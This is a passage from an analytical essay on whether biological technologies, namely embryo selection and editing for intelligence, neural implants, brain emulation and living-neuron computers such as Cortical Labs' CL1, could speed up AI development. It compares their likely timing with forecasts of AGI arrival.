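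Published estimates come close to what this formula gives. Using 2016 data, Branwen's *Embryo selection* estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points with the best score then available, and 9 with the best possible score based on common genetic variants. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by the pseudonymous GeneSmith and kman, estimates 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for two hundred. A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, also gets 6 points, from a simulation of 100,000 families, but treats that as the maximum achievable. The scores available when it appeared explained 4.9% of the variation in IQ, against a ceiling of 14%, and the formula gives less than 4 points for 4.9%.

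Enthusiasts and sceptics roughly agree on the size of the gain and argue mostly about whether it matters. *Science fictions* points out that a person's scores on an IQ test taken twice, thirty days apart, differ by 8 points on average. Ten is also an optimistic number of healthy embryos.

A newer score may be somewhat better. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), Tobias Wolfram and other scientists at Herasight, which sells embryo screening, tested their score on pairs of siblings and reported a correlation of 0.45 with intelligence, which would mean about 7 points from ten embryos. Without a correction for the unreliability of short tests, the correlation is about 0.36, just under the sceptic's ceiling. The score predicts less well for people of non-European ancestry, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Herasight keeps the details of how it was built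 secret. According to Live Science (2026), companies in this business are under little obligation to reveal the studies behind their services, and there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before parents rely on it.

Tests on siblings matter because a score can reflect a family's circumstances as well as its genes. Emily Merchant writes in a UC Davis article that one score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Parents choosing between their own embryos can benefit only from the part of a score that predicts differences between siblings. Most of them also don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, so the average gain in practice will be lower than the formula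 suggests.

Editing an embryo's genes could in theory do much more than choosing among embryos, because it can change unfavourable variants. GeneSmith and kman estimate that 500 edits would add about 50 points. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui made the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but GeneSmith, who co-founded a company in this field, thinks He Jiankui's method allows perhaps five edits per embryo, far too few to affect intelligence. Making hundreds would mean editing stem cells in repeated rounds, then turning one into an embryo. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a 2024 survey, Benson-Tilsen identifies the main obstacle as the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Scientists do not fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs, or how to produce them.

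The 50-point figure is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that hundreds of small effects, estimated from people who carry ordinary mixtures of variants, would simply add up in one child. GeneSmith and kman defend this with evidence from farming, where breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining variants that already existed. They concede that breeders had many generations to notice mistakes. *Science fictions* gives a reason to doubt the estimates themselves. In one large British dataset, variants associated with higher intelligence when a child carried them tended to go with lower intelligence when only the parents carried them. Nobody has a good explanation, and the essay suggests that some unknown source of error is distorting the scores.

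Researchers have proposed editing the genes of adult brain cells to raise the intelligence of people who are already alive. Benson-Tilsen's survey optimistically estimates that this could add at most two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Getting the editors into enough cells is difficult, the editors can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect neurons to electronics, are already experimental treatments for conditions such as paralysis. They look much less promising as a way to raise intelligence, because nobody knows how to write software that would help a brain think. Benson-Tilsen prefers using implants to link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. He guesses that a large effect would take more than a million connections. Implants at the time of the survey had fewer than ten thousand, and their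 electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.

So only the weak method exists today. *FAQ*, an essay on why weak amplification deserves less effort than strong, says that no current method realistically adds even half a standard deviation (7.5 points) on average, though embryo selection comes close. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method within five to ten years. The children would then have to grow up, and that delay is the most common objection to expecting any effect on AI.

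### Where the extra brainpower would go

*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless somebody had solved alignment first, and asks which kinds of work would speed up most if human intelligence were amplified. Benson-Tilsen wrote it as a serious attempt to doubt his own position. He doesn't believe every argument in it, but says some of them give him pause.

He loosely divides capabilities research into "Red" research, which uses large training runs to scale up ideas that already work, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. At any given moment, Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but over decades Blue research does more to bring AGI closer.

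Amplification would probably help Blue research most directly, because a researcher who is stuck for an idea gains more from a brilliant colleague than one who is waiting for chips or money. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that very clever people are drawn to ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone, and that society offers them few better options. Many small Blue groups now work separately, and there may be a threshold at which enough able people connect them for difficult ideas to start moving quickly.

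AI research would be harder to regulate if it needed only a few people with ordinary computers and a good theory. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its energy use, heat and chips, but they would have little chance of finding such a group and would struggle even to define what they were looking for.

Red research depends less on difficult ideas, so each additional genius matters less to it. But it offers high salaries and prestige, and as its products spread through the economy, it attracts more investment, which pays for more recruitment. Benson-Tilsen notes that people have kept joining Red research in large numbers even though warnings about AI are now widespread. A gifted child who grows up aware of the warnings and the salaries might well join too. AI companies could deliberately recruit amplified people, or hurry to finish AGI before those people were old enough to compete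 with them or stop them.

Alignment research may benefit less from the same talent. Someone working on capabilities can run an experiment and see whether it improved the system, and a new training method can often be combined with many existing designs, so one success leads to others. Benson-Tilsen argues that in alignment, the most important problems may appear only in an actual AGI, and progress often consists of learning why an approach cannot work. He compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that whole families of proof cannot work. Newcomers to the problem must understand most of those results before they can contribute, which makes the work hard to divide among many people. He adds that alignment requires patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, traits that are not closely tied to a high IQ.

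How convincing this is depends on what alignment research is like. Someone who thinks people can learn how to align later models by experimenting on today's should expect alignment to be much easier to speed up than Benson-Tilsen does. The point about money is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a theory of alignment and describes what gifted people already do.

### How many more gifted people

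A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. Suppose IQ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 0.135% of people then score above 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean. If everyone in a group gained 5 points, 145 would be only 2.67 standard deviations above the group's new mean, and about 0.383% would exceed it, or 2.8 times as many.

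If 1% of births receive the 5 points, the share above 145 in that generation becomes

0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 0.383% ≈ 0.1375%

which is a rise of about 1.8%. In a generation of a million births, 10,000 would receive the treatment, and the number of people above 145 would go from about 1,350 to about 1,375.

This calculation assumes that the bell curve still describes people at the extremes, that the treatment adds the same 5 points of real ability to every treated child, and that the families who use it are typical. The last assumption is probably the least realistic. If the treated children would have averaged 115 without the treatment, with the same spread, the same 5 points would raise the total number of people above 145 by nearly 19%, because many more of these children would already be close to 145. A developer who wants to know how much a method would add to the supply of gifted people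 should therefore find out both how well it works and who will use it.

Stronger methods increase the number of highly intelligent people far more than wider use of weak ones. *FAQ* makes the same kind of calculation for people with an IQ of 160 or more. There would be about 1.6 times as many if a random 10% of the population gained half a standard deviation, and about 50 times as many if only 1% gained three standard deviations.

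More gifted people do not automatically mean more danger, since it matters what they do. The numbers in the next example are invented. Suppose that of every 10,000 people above 145, 1,000 work on AI capabilities and 50 on alignment, and that amplification adds 184 people, the same 1.8% as before. The fields then grow as follows:

| What the 184 extra people do | Growth in capabilities | Growth in alignment |
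|---|---|---|
| Choose careers as others do (18 capabilities, 1 alignment) | 1.8% | about 2% |
| Follow the money (40 capabilities, 0 alignment) | 4% | 0% |
| Take the danger seriously (18 capabilities, 10 alignment) | 1.8% | 20% |

Alignment is a much smaller field than capabilities research here, so nine more recruits would transform it but barely affect capabilities research. A modest change in what gifted people want to work on could matter more than how many of them there are.

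Equal growth in both fields would still be harmful. Suppose capabilities researchers are twenty years from AGI and alignment researchers are thirty years from knowing how to make it safe. If each field speeds up in proportion to its gifted staff, which surely exaggerates their importance, an equal 1.8% speedup brings AGI forward by about four months, and it still arrives before researchers know how to make it safe. Lawmakers, who work no faster than before, have four months less. Benson-Tilsen makes this point without the numbers, arguing that if alignment is losing the race, speeding up both sides does not help it win. For alignment to finish first in this example, it would have to speed up by about half relative to capabilities, which would require roughly 26 of the 184 newcomers, or one in seven, to choose it.

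Benson-Tilsen also argues that capabilities research can use people who are merely quite clever, while alignment benefits mainly from the extremely clever. Most of the people helped by a weak method would still be nowhere near genius. For every 10,000 treated births, a gain of 5 IQ points would add about 940 people above 115 but only about one above 160. But the number above 160 would grow by a factor of nearly four, compared with 1.6 for the number above 115. If alignment depends on a handful of exceptional people, even a weak method could help alignment more than capabilities, provided that those people choose to work on it.

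### The case that amplification lowers the risk

Benson-Tilsen sets out the other side in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). His shortest argument is a reversal test taken from Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. The test has some force against general objections to amplification. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), which asks effective altruists to support the field, says that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point by protecting people from lead. It would be perverse to oppose this work because some of the children might grow up to build AGI.

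Even so, the reversal test is weaker evidence than it seems, because laws, schools and professional norms have adapted to people as they are. As discussed in part 2, a fast change could disrupt them even if the new level of intelligence would be better in the long run. A society arguing bitterly over who may enhance their children would have less attention for AI.

A better argument is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is similarly easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. Developers can fail to build AGI repeatedly and learn from each attempt. But if the first success kills everyone, the people trying to make AGI safe get only one attempt and have to work out how to do so beforehand. Careful thought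 therefore helps them more than it helps developers, and intelligence amplification would supply more of it.

This is in some tension with part 2. Alignment research may need intelligence more than capabilities research does and still use it less effectively. Which effect is larger depends on how much alignment research is limited by its researchers' intelligence, which nobody has measured. A commenter on *New cause area* also doubts the premise, suggesting that people who can implement existing ideas may be scarcer than new ideas. Benson-Tilsen replies that both are probably scarce.

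He also hopes that amplification would weaken the reasons for building AGI. Supporters of AGI promise cures, longer lives and cheap energy, and if millions of human geniuses were already delivering those things, fewer people would want to risk building it. A richer society might also treat its clever children better, so that fewer of them went into AI out of loneliness or resentment, though he calls this speculative. Both hopes require the benefits to arrive before AGI. Even then, AI companies would still have a commercial reason to build machines that work for less than people do.

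Another hope is that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger and stop. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Few people, for example, convince themselves that they can jump off a roof and fly. Today's AI researchers would also find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were plainly cleverer and better informed than they are all said that AGI was deadly.

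Heads of AI companies already describe the risks of AI clearly but keep competing, partly because each expects the others to continue regardless. More intelligence might help them find a way out, but it would not remove the incentive to compete.

Wide access is part of the safety argument as well as a moral duty. Benson-Tilsen believes that most people do not want anyone to build dangerous AI, and that societies usually rely on the majority to restrain the few who would build it anyway. If only a small group were amplified, it might escape the majority's control, or an ambitious minority might capture the technology, whereas amplifying everybody would also make the majority better at restraining people. On this view, releasing a cheap method to all could be safer than selling an expensive one to a few, even though it would produce more gifted people.

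One objection is that many of those people would join AI companies. He replies that a society that steers its smartest members into dangerous work has a serious problem, and that solving it will take intelligence. That may be true in the long run, but the first amplified generation would choose its careers before anyone had used its talents to solve that problem.

### Intelligence and wisdom

Part 2 compares the danger to that of a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Amplification that raised IQ but not judgement might have a similar effect on a civilisation that is already inventing dangerous technologies faster than it learns to handle them.

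A commenter under the essay argues that a high IQ does not bring good judgement. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and points out that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago, one could say that they had never thought about it, but that is no longer a good excuse. The commenter concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them, apparently has little to do with intelligence. If so, raising intelligence would do little to improve strategic competence, which is what humanity lacks most, and could easily create new and harder problems.

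The exact number is doubtful. Someone in the discussion objected that the estimate used an average from the richest and healthiest countries, so the commenter tried other assumptions and got anything from 1 million to 7.5 million. The worked example may be unreliable for the same reason, since small changes in the mean have large effects at the top of the distribution. The argument works with any of these numbers, but its weakness is that it treats working on AI risk as the mark of good judgement. Some of those millions may have thought about the subject and disagreed, and many have no obvious way to contribute.

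Benson-Tilsen takes the objection seriously and offers only a tentative answer. He groups strategic competence with other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very different from oneself and organising large groups. Each seems to need high intelligence together with traits that nobody has properly identified. Extra IQ would add a lot in someone who has those traits, but it could make up for a lack of them only slowly, with hard work and the right ideas to learn from. If he is right, amplification is still valuable, but a good upbringing and a sane intellectual culture become much more important.

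If amplified people resemble today's clever people, only a few will have the missing traits, but the rest will be more capable too. Those few might achieve enough to protect everyone else, just as a small number of scientists make many of the important discoveries, or the others might act first. Neither essay settles which would happen, and this matters more to the final balance than whether a method adds 5 or 7 points.

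Part 2 suggests that the first people to use amplification, or their parents, may also be unusually willing to break norms and unusually optimistic about technology, and so less likely to listen to warnings about AI. If these first users formed a close community, they might reinforce one another's mistakes, and the public might trust them too much. Open access would help because a larger and more varied group would be less likely to think alike.

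Some people would prefer to improve character along with intelligence. One commenter on *New cause area* worries about "unaligned" superintelligent humans and suggests that philanthropists who subsidise cognitive enhancement could make the subsidy conditional on voluntary moral enhancement, but recognises that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. A more basic problem is that geneticists can build a score for intelligence because very large numbers of people have taken intelligence tests, but no comparable test of wisdom exists. Another commenter, under part 2, argues that inventing one and collecting enough data to base an amplification method on it would take far too long. Benson-Tilsen is interested in trying to measure wisdom, but thinks that teaching better ideas to people intelligent enough to use them could also increase it.

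## Living neurons used as computers

The remaining route from biology to faster AI is to compute with living neurons, which requires neither a brain map nor smarter people. Laboratories grow neurons on a chip, send them information as electrical pulses, and treat their activity as the output of a computation. Two companies already let outsiders use such neurons over the internet. The neurons cannot yet do much, but they are an unusual case for a developer considering release, because anyone who copies the software would still need to obtain living cells.

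### Signals in, activity out

Technicians start with a little blood or skin, turn some of its cells into stem cells, and turn those into neurons. They settle the neurons on a multi-electrode array, a plate of tiny electrodes that can deliver pulses and also detect spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons fire. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a joint study by the Australian company Cortical Labs and Honda, write the computation as

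*y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*)))

Here *x* is the input, such as the position of a ball. The encoder *e*, an ordinary program, turns it into a pattern of pulses. The biological culture *b* responds with spikes, and the decoder *d*, another program, turns the spikes into an action or answer *y*. The system then sends the culture feedback, which is more pulses that depend on how good *y* was. The neurons adjust their connections in response, so *b* is slightly different next time.

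Nobody sets those connections directly, the way training sets the connections in an artificial network. If the encoder and decoder stay fixed while performance improves, the culture must have changed. If the encoder and decoder are also learning, it is much harder to tell what the neurons contributed.

### Pong

Cortical Labs' first well-known system was DishBrain, in which mouse or human neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified game of *Pong*. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, using "sentience" to mean only that the cells respond adaptively to sensory input. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position to the neurons. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance. Software compared the activity in fixed "motor" regions of the culture to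 move the paddle up or down.

The feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory that neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable. The neurons received a tenth of a second of regular pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed.

The team ran 399 sessions, most of them with neurons and the rest as controls, which included arrays without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received both the ball's position and the feedback had longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five. In another 486 sessions, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not improve. These results are good evidence that the cells adapted, but they didn't reliably retain what they had learned and seemed to start over in each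 session.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared neural cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each algorithm trained on 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a 20-minute session. The cultures finished with longer rallies than any of the algorithms, even when the algorithms received the ball's position in much the same form as the cultures did. Algorithms working from the screen image overtook the cultures after training on tens of thousands of games.

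The cultures needed fewer games than small artificial networks that started untrained, but they didn't necessarily learn in less time, because a computer can play a simulated game far faster than real time and neurons cannot. The human cells also played worse than the controls at the start of their sessions, which makes their percentage improvement look better than their final play.

### Reservoirs and organoids

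In reservoir computing, an engineer sends an input into a complicated system, such as a culture of neurons, records the activity that follows, and trains a simple program to read the answer from it. Only the program has to learn the task, so the neurons just need to respond differently to inputs that the program must tell apart. In *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025), some electrodes deliver an image of a digit to a culture, others record its response, and a linear classifier learns which responses go with which digit.

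The best-known living reservoir is Brainoware, which Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University introduced in 2023. It uses a brain organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells. According to the review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, its accuracy on a speech recognition task rose from about 51% to 78% after training. That score measures the organoid and its decoding software together. The result shows that brain tissue can serve as a reservoir, but engineers can also simulate a reservoir on an ordinary computer, so it doesn't show that AI developers have a reason to use tissue.

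### Newer tests on the CL1

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a self-contained unit that combines an electrode array with life support for up to about 800,000 neurons. Zhou and colleagues used 26 cultures in CL1 units to search for good ways of delivering information to the neurons. Each culture had to find food on a six-by-six grid. A sensor provided one of three signals: the smell was strongest ahead, strongest to the left, or strongest either to the right or behind. The culture's activity then determined whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently produced learning.

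In the best 1% of configurations, the culture's action matched the one indicated by the smell 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Choosing the best configurations afterwards exaggerates the effect, and in the top 10% the figure rose only from 35% to 42%. But the encoder and decoder were fixed, and arrays with no cells did far worse, so some of the improvement probably came from the neurons.

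The cultures scored up to 1.25 times as much as an artificial network that was allowed the same number of moves, and the network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. The network was tiny, with one hidden layer of eight units. The study deliberately excluded hand-written rules from the comparison. A program with three rules, one for each sensor reading, would match the smell every time.

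*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside group's test of the CL1 on a more familiar problem, telling handwritten zeros from ones. Working from Dresden, the group rented a unit in Melbourne and shrank each image to four pixels by four, one pixel for each of 16 electrodes. The best session reached 95.6% accuracy, but a decoder trained on the culture's responses had already reached 91.9% before any feedback. With every other encoding method they tried, accuracy fell once feedback began. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%. A session of 1,000 images took three hours, whereas standard software recognises all ten digits almost perfectly in seconds.

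### Who is playing *Doom*?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a three-dimensional shooting game from 1993. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons played clumsily and their character often died, but that the neurons combined with a learning algorithm did better than the algorithm alone.

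The software did much more here than in *Pong*. Cole explains in *doom-neuron*, the public code for the demonstration, that an artificial network learns to turn the game into pulses, choosing their frequency and strength and which electrodes deliver them. A decoder then takes a weighted sum of the culture's spikes to select an action. Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, told Thought Economics (2026) that a conventional network did the visual processing and reduced the picture to a position for the neurons.

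Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, doubts that the neurons were responsible for the play, and quotes Cole's warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts making the decisions. But the warning concerns only an optional, more complex decoder, not the simple one in the video, and Cole suspects that random spikes from the simulator may have caused the problem. Cole also reports that the system learned nothing when it received random spikes, or no spikes, instead of the culture's.

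A culture that only relays signals could produce the same result in that test. If the encoder learns which pulses trigger which spikes, replacing the spikes with noise will ruin the play even if the neurons have learned nothing. Cole froze the encoder and still saw improvement, which is better evidence. But Cole gives no figures and doesn't say whether the decoder was also frozen. The neurons may well have learned something, but the demonstration can't show how much, and it is little help to an AI developer deciding whether to replace any silicon with cells.

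### Could this speed up AI soon?

The usual argument for living neurons is that they save energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Guo told Scientific American that silicon with similar computing power would need at least a million times as much. But that comparison is for a whole brain, and a CL1 unit has far fewer neurons. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 units and found a median of 22.7 watts, so a typical unit uses about as much power as a brain to support roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons. A workstation with a graphics chip might use 600 watts, but it does vastly more work. Nobody yet knows how to measure what a culture computes, so work per watt can't yet be compared fairly.

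Learning from few examples would be more valuable to AI developers if it carried over to harder tasks. So far the evidence comes from simple games, where the cultures were compared with small, previously untrained neural networks. The cultures' poor memory between sessions is also a serious weakness, since an AI system's usefulness depends largely on keeping what it has learned.

However well a culture remembers its training, that training is lost when the culture dies. A CL1 can keep a culture alive for up to six months, and Cortical Labs let its neurons mature on the chip for 60 days before testing them. Nobody can copy a trained culture the way developers can copy a trained artificial network onto thousands of machines, so each new culture has to learn from the beginning.

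A new culture may also need different settings. Neurons settle unevenly on the electrode array, so an electrode that works well in one culture may detect almost no activity in another. Schottlender and colleagues lost accuracy when activity in their culture became concentrated in one small area, and adjusting the electrodes did not restore it. However, Zhou and colleagues found that their best settings also worked in cultures they had not used to find them.

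Another limit is how little information can get in or out. A CL1 has 60 usable electrodes for hundreds of thousands of neurons. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that uses organoids, has eight per organoid, and flat electrodes reach only the neurons on an organoid's surface. This limit is why the digits had to shrink to 16 pixels. Adding neurons would not solve the problem, and Chong says Cortical Labs is instead looking for the smallest culture that still behaves intelligently.

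Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence built from living neurons might arrive before AGI. Nothing published since makes that look likely. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) estimates that the technology is years or decades away from competing with mainstream chips, and the experiments fit that estimate. Living neurons are very unlikely to do a noticeable share of AI's computing in the next few years.

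Living neurons could still affect AI indirectly. The Biological Computing Company, founded by two neurosurgeons, records how neuron cultures respond to images and video, models the responses mathematically, and turns the models into software for AI systems. Garfinkle (2026), in *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million*, lists its early uses as improving images, speeding up classification and generating better video, but doesn't give measurements of these benefits. The founders hope to have live neurons working inside data centres in five to ten years. Customers don't need neurons to use the company's current products, so if it found a very useful method, that method could spread as easily as any other software. This approach is much closer to borrowing ideas from the brain than to computing with cells, and it is the more plausible way for this work to speed up AI.

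### Renting the cells

The CL1 has a list price of $35,000. Renting one through the Cortical Cloud costs about $2,170 a month, or about $1,600 each for ten units over six months, according to RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026). The service is open to the public, but the number of machines is small. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reports 120 units at the Melbourne site and plans for around 1,000 in Singapore. DayOne, the data centre company involved, said the Singapore project would begin with a single rack of 20. The partners showed a prototype there in August 2026.

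FinalSpark rents time on living tissue too. Its Neuroplatform gives remote users access to 16 organoids, which can stay active for about 100 days. Users write Python programs that stimulate the neurons and record their responses. *Biocomputing* reports that FinalSpark gave nine universities free access and serves other researchers. In the company's paper, *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024), "open" means that researchers elsewhere can use the system. FinalSpark keeps the organoids and equipment, so this is not open-sourcing.

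Cortical Labs has made more of its work public. Anyone can use its programming interface and a CL1 simulator. The *Doom* code is public, the DishBrain team deposited its data and analysis code, and Zhou and colleagues describe how to grow the cultures, including the coating on the chip and the schedule for changing the nutrient fluid.

### Physical supply as a form of control

A person who downloads the *Doom* code can run it against the simulator, but the simulator's spikes are random, and Cole found that the system learns nothing from random spikes. To get further, that person needs living neurons, an array, and a way to keep the cells warm, fed and free of infection for months. Schottlender and colleagues rented instead, but the supply of cultures was too limited for them to test every method equally.

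A company that hosts the cells can publish its software, sell the hardware or time on it, and still have some control over who uses the system, because it can turn a customer away or end a rental. This is a form of managed access. The company has less control over someone who has bought a CL1, though the buyer will need a new culture within about six months.

This control depends on how hard it is for others to build their own system. Chong says a laboratory with a £5 million grant might spend £1–2 million on hardware before running an experiment. Other firms sell electrode arrays, and Kagan says a small sample of blood or skin can provide an indefinite supply of neurons. But growing them takes skill, and the Singapore prototype relies on NUS Medicine, where a professor of neuroscience supervises the work (NUS Medicine, 2026). As with brain mapping, these barriers hold back small laboratories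 much more than large AI companies.

Code that works only with living cells is safer to publish than code that works without them, because anyone who wants to use it also needs the cells. This barrier doesn't prevent misuse of a learning rule or algorithm that someone extracts from the cells, since an AI developer could run it on ordinary chips.

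## Whether biology can matter at the present speed of AI progress

Most of what biology might offer AI is years away, and AI is improving quickly without it. Companies built this year's models without a mouse brain map or a more intelligent generation of people, and they won't need either for next year's. If AGI arrives before the biology is ready, publishing the biology cannot make AGI arrive sooner, and a developer can base the decision to release it on other considerations.

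Benson-Tilsen calls this a very common objection to his work on reprogenetics, and he accepts part of it. If AGI comes within fifteen years, he thinks reprogenetics will be almost useless for preparing for it. By the same reasoning, reprogenetics would do almost no harm by speeding AGI up. But the objection depends on how soon a technology could have an effect, which varies enormously between technologies.

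### How long the biology takes

A complete mouse connectome is probably the nearest of the large goals. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that one would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion in human proofreading alone. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, now sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million. The change is partly due to expansion microscopy and E11 Bio's barcodes, and partly due to AI. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts the proofreading about eightyfold. The project would still need funding, and official plans are slower. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

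Schons puts a human emulation in the late 2040s or well after, and AI may not bring that date forward much. Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and are limited by the speed of chemistry.

Even with AGI, emulating a human brain would take months because cells take time to grow. The author who estimated that $100 million of emulation funding would speed up AI by about a day also considered how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Neurons need one to three months to mature before experiments can start, so working out how they change would take three to twelve months. Testing the method on a mouse would take another two to four months, and so would scanning a human brain. The total is about six months if everything works the first time, and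 more likely over a year. On this view, a finished human emulation would come after AGI, so it couldn't speed up AGI's arrival. An earlier one wouldn't help much either, because an hour of its thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person. The concern that emulation research could speed up AI therefore applies to the partial emulations made along the way.

AI agents are also poor at planning laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria, but these reflected what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible plan. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had much of the relevant knowledge, which suggests they could improve quickly.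 Better planning would reduce the number of wasted experiments, but neurons would take just as long to mature.

Reprogenetics has the longest delay. A child from an embryo chosen today might begin research around 2050 and would gain a few IQ points at most. A strong genetic method would first need perhaps five to ten years of well-funded development, so the first researchers born through it would start work in the late 2050s.

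Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would be faster without something like a Manhattan Project. Researchers can learn which genes are associated with intelligence from the billions of people already alive, but they have no comparable evidence about how to improve an adult brain. They would have to try something, wait months or years, and try again, which he expects to take decades.

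### How fast AI is moving

AI progress would leave biology even further behind if AI began to do AI research well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that research, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI laboratories work on, such as selecting training data. The tested model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end chip. They paid 24 experts to attempt the problems under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

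A model counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it reached the same score with half the computing, such as 10 hours instead of 20. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

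Models are getting much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The problems also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.

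Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some components of the work, but people were still involved. But in an interview a month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

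These statements are compatible if AI now does a lot of the work on each model but has not yet made progress faster overall, perhaps because people or chips still limit the rest of the work. The safety report is better evidence on speed because it assessed that question directly, though Google was assessing itself.

Forecasters disagree by a decade or more. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In a debate that November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

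### Putting the dates together

A simple model shows how much this disagreement matters for biology. Suppose that in every year AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. If the chance that it has arrived reaches one half after *m* years, the chance that it is still to come after *t* years is

0.5^(*t*/*m*)

Taking Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 as the dates by which the odds are even gives *m* = 4 and *m* = 14.

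| Biological result | Years from now | Chance AGI is still to come (even odds by 2030) | Chance AGI is still to come (even odds by 2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers try a brain learning rule published today | 1 | 84% | 95% |
| First mouse connectome | 5 | 42% | 78% |
| First human emulation | 22 | 2% | 34% |
| Child from an embryo chosen today starts research | 24 | 2% | 30% |
| Child from a strong genetic method starts research | 32 | under 1% | 21% |

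The biological dates are optimistic, and neither forecaster used this model. Erdil himself puts more probability on the next few years than the model does. Still, a reader can mostly ignore the bottom three rows if they accept Patel's date, but not if they accept Erdil's. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should give the last row a chance of about 10%, which is small but not negligible.

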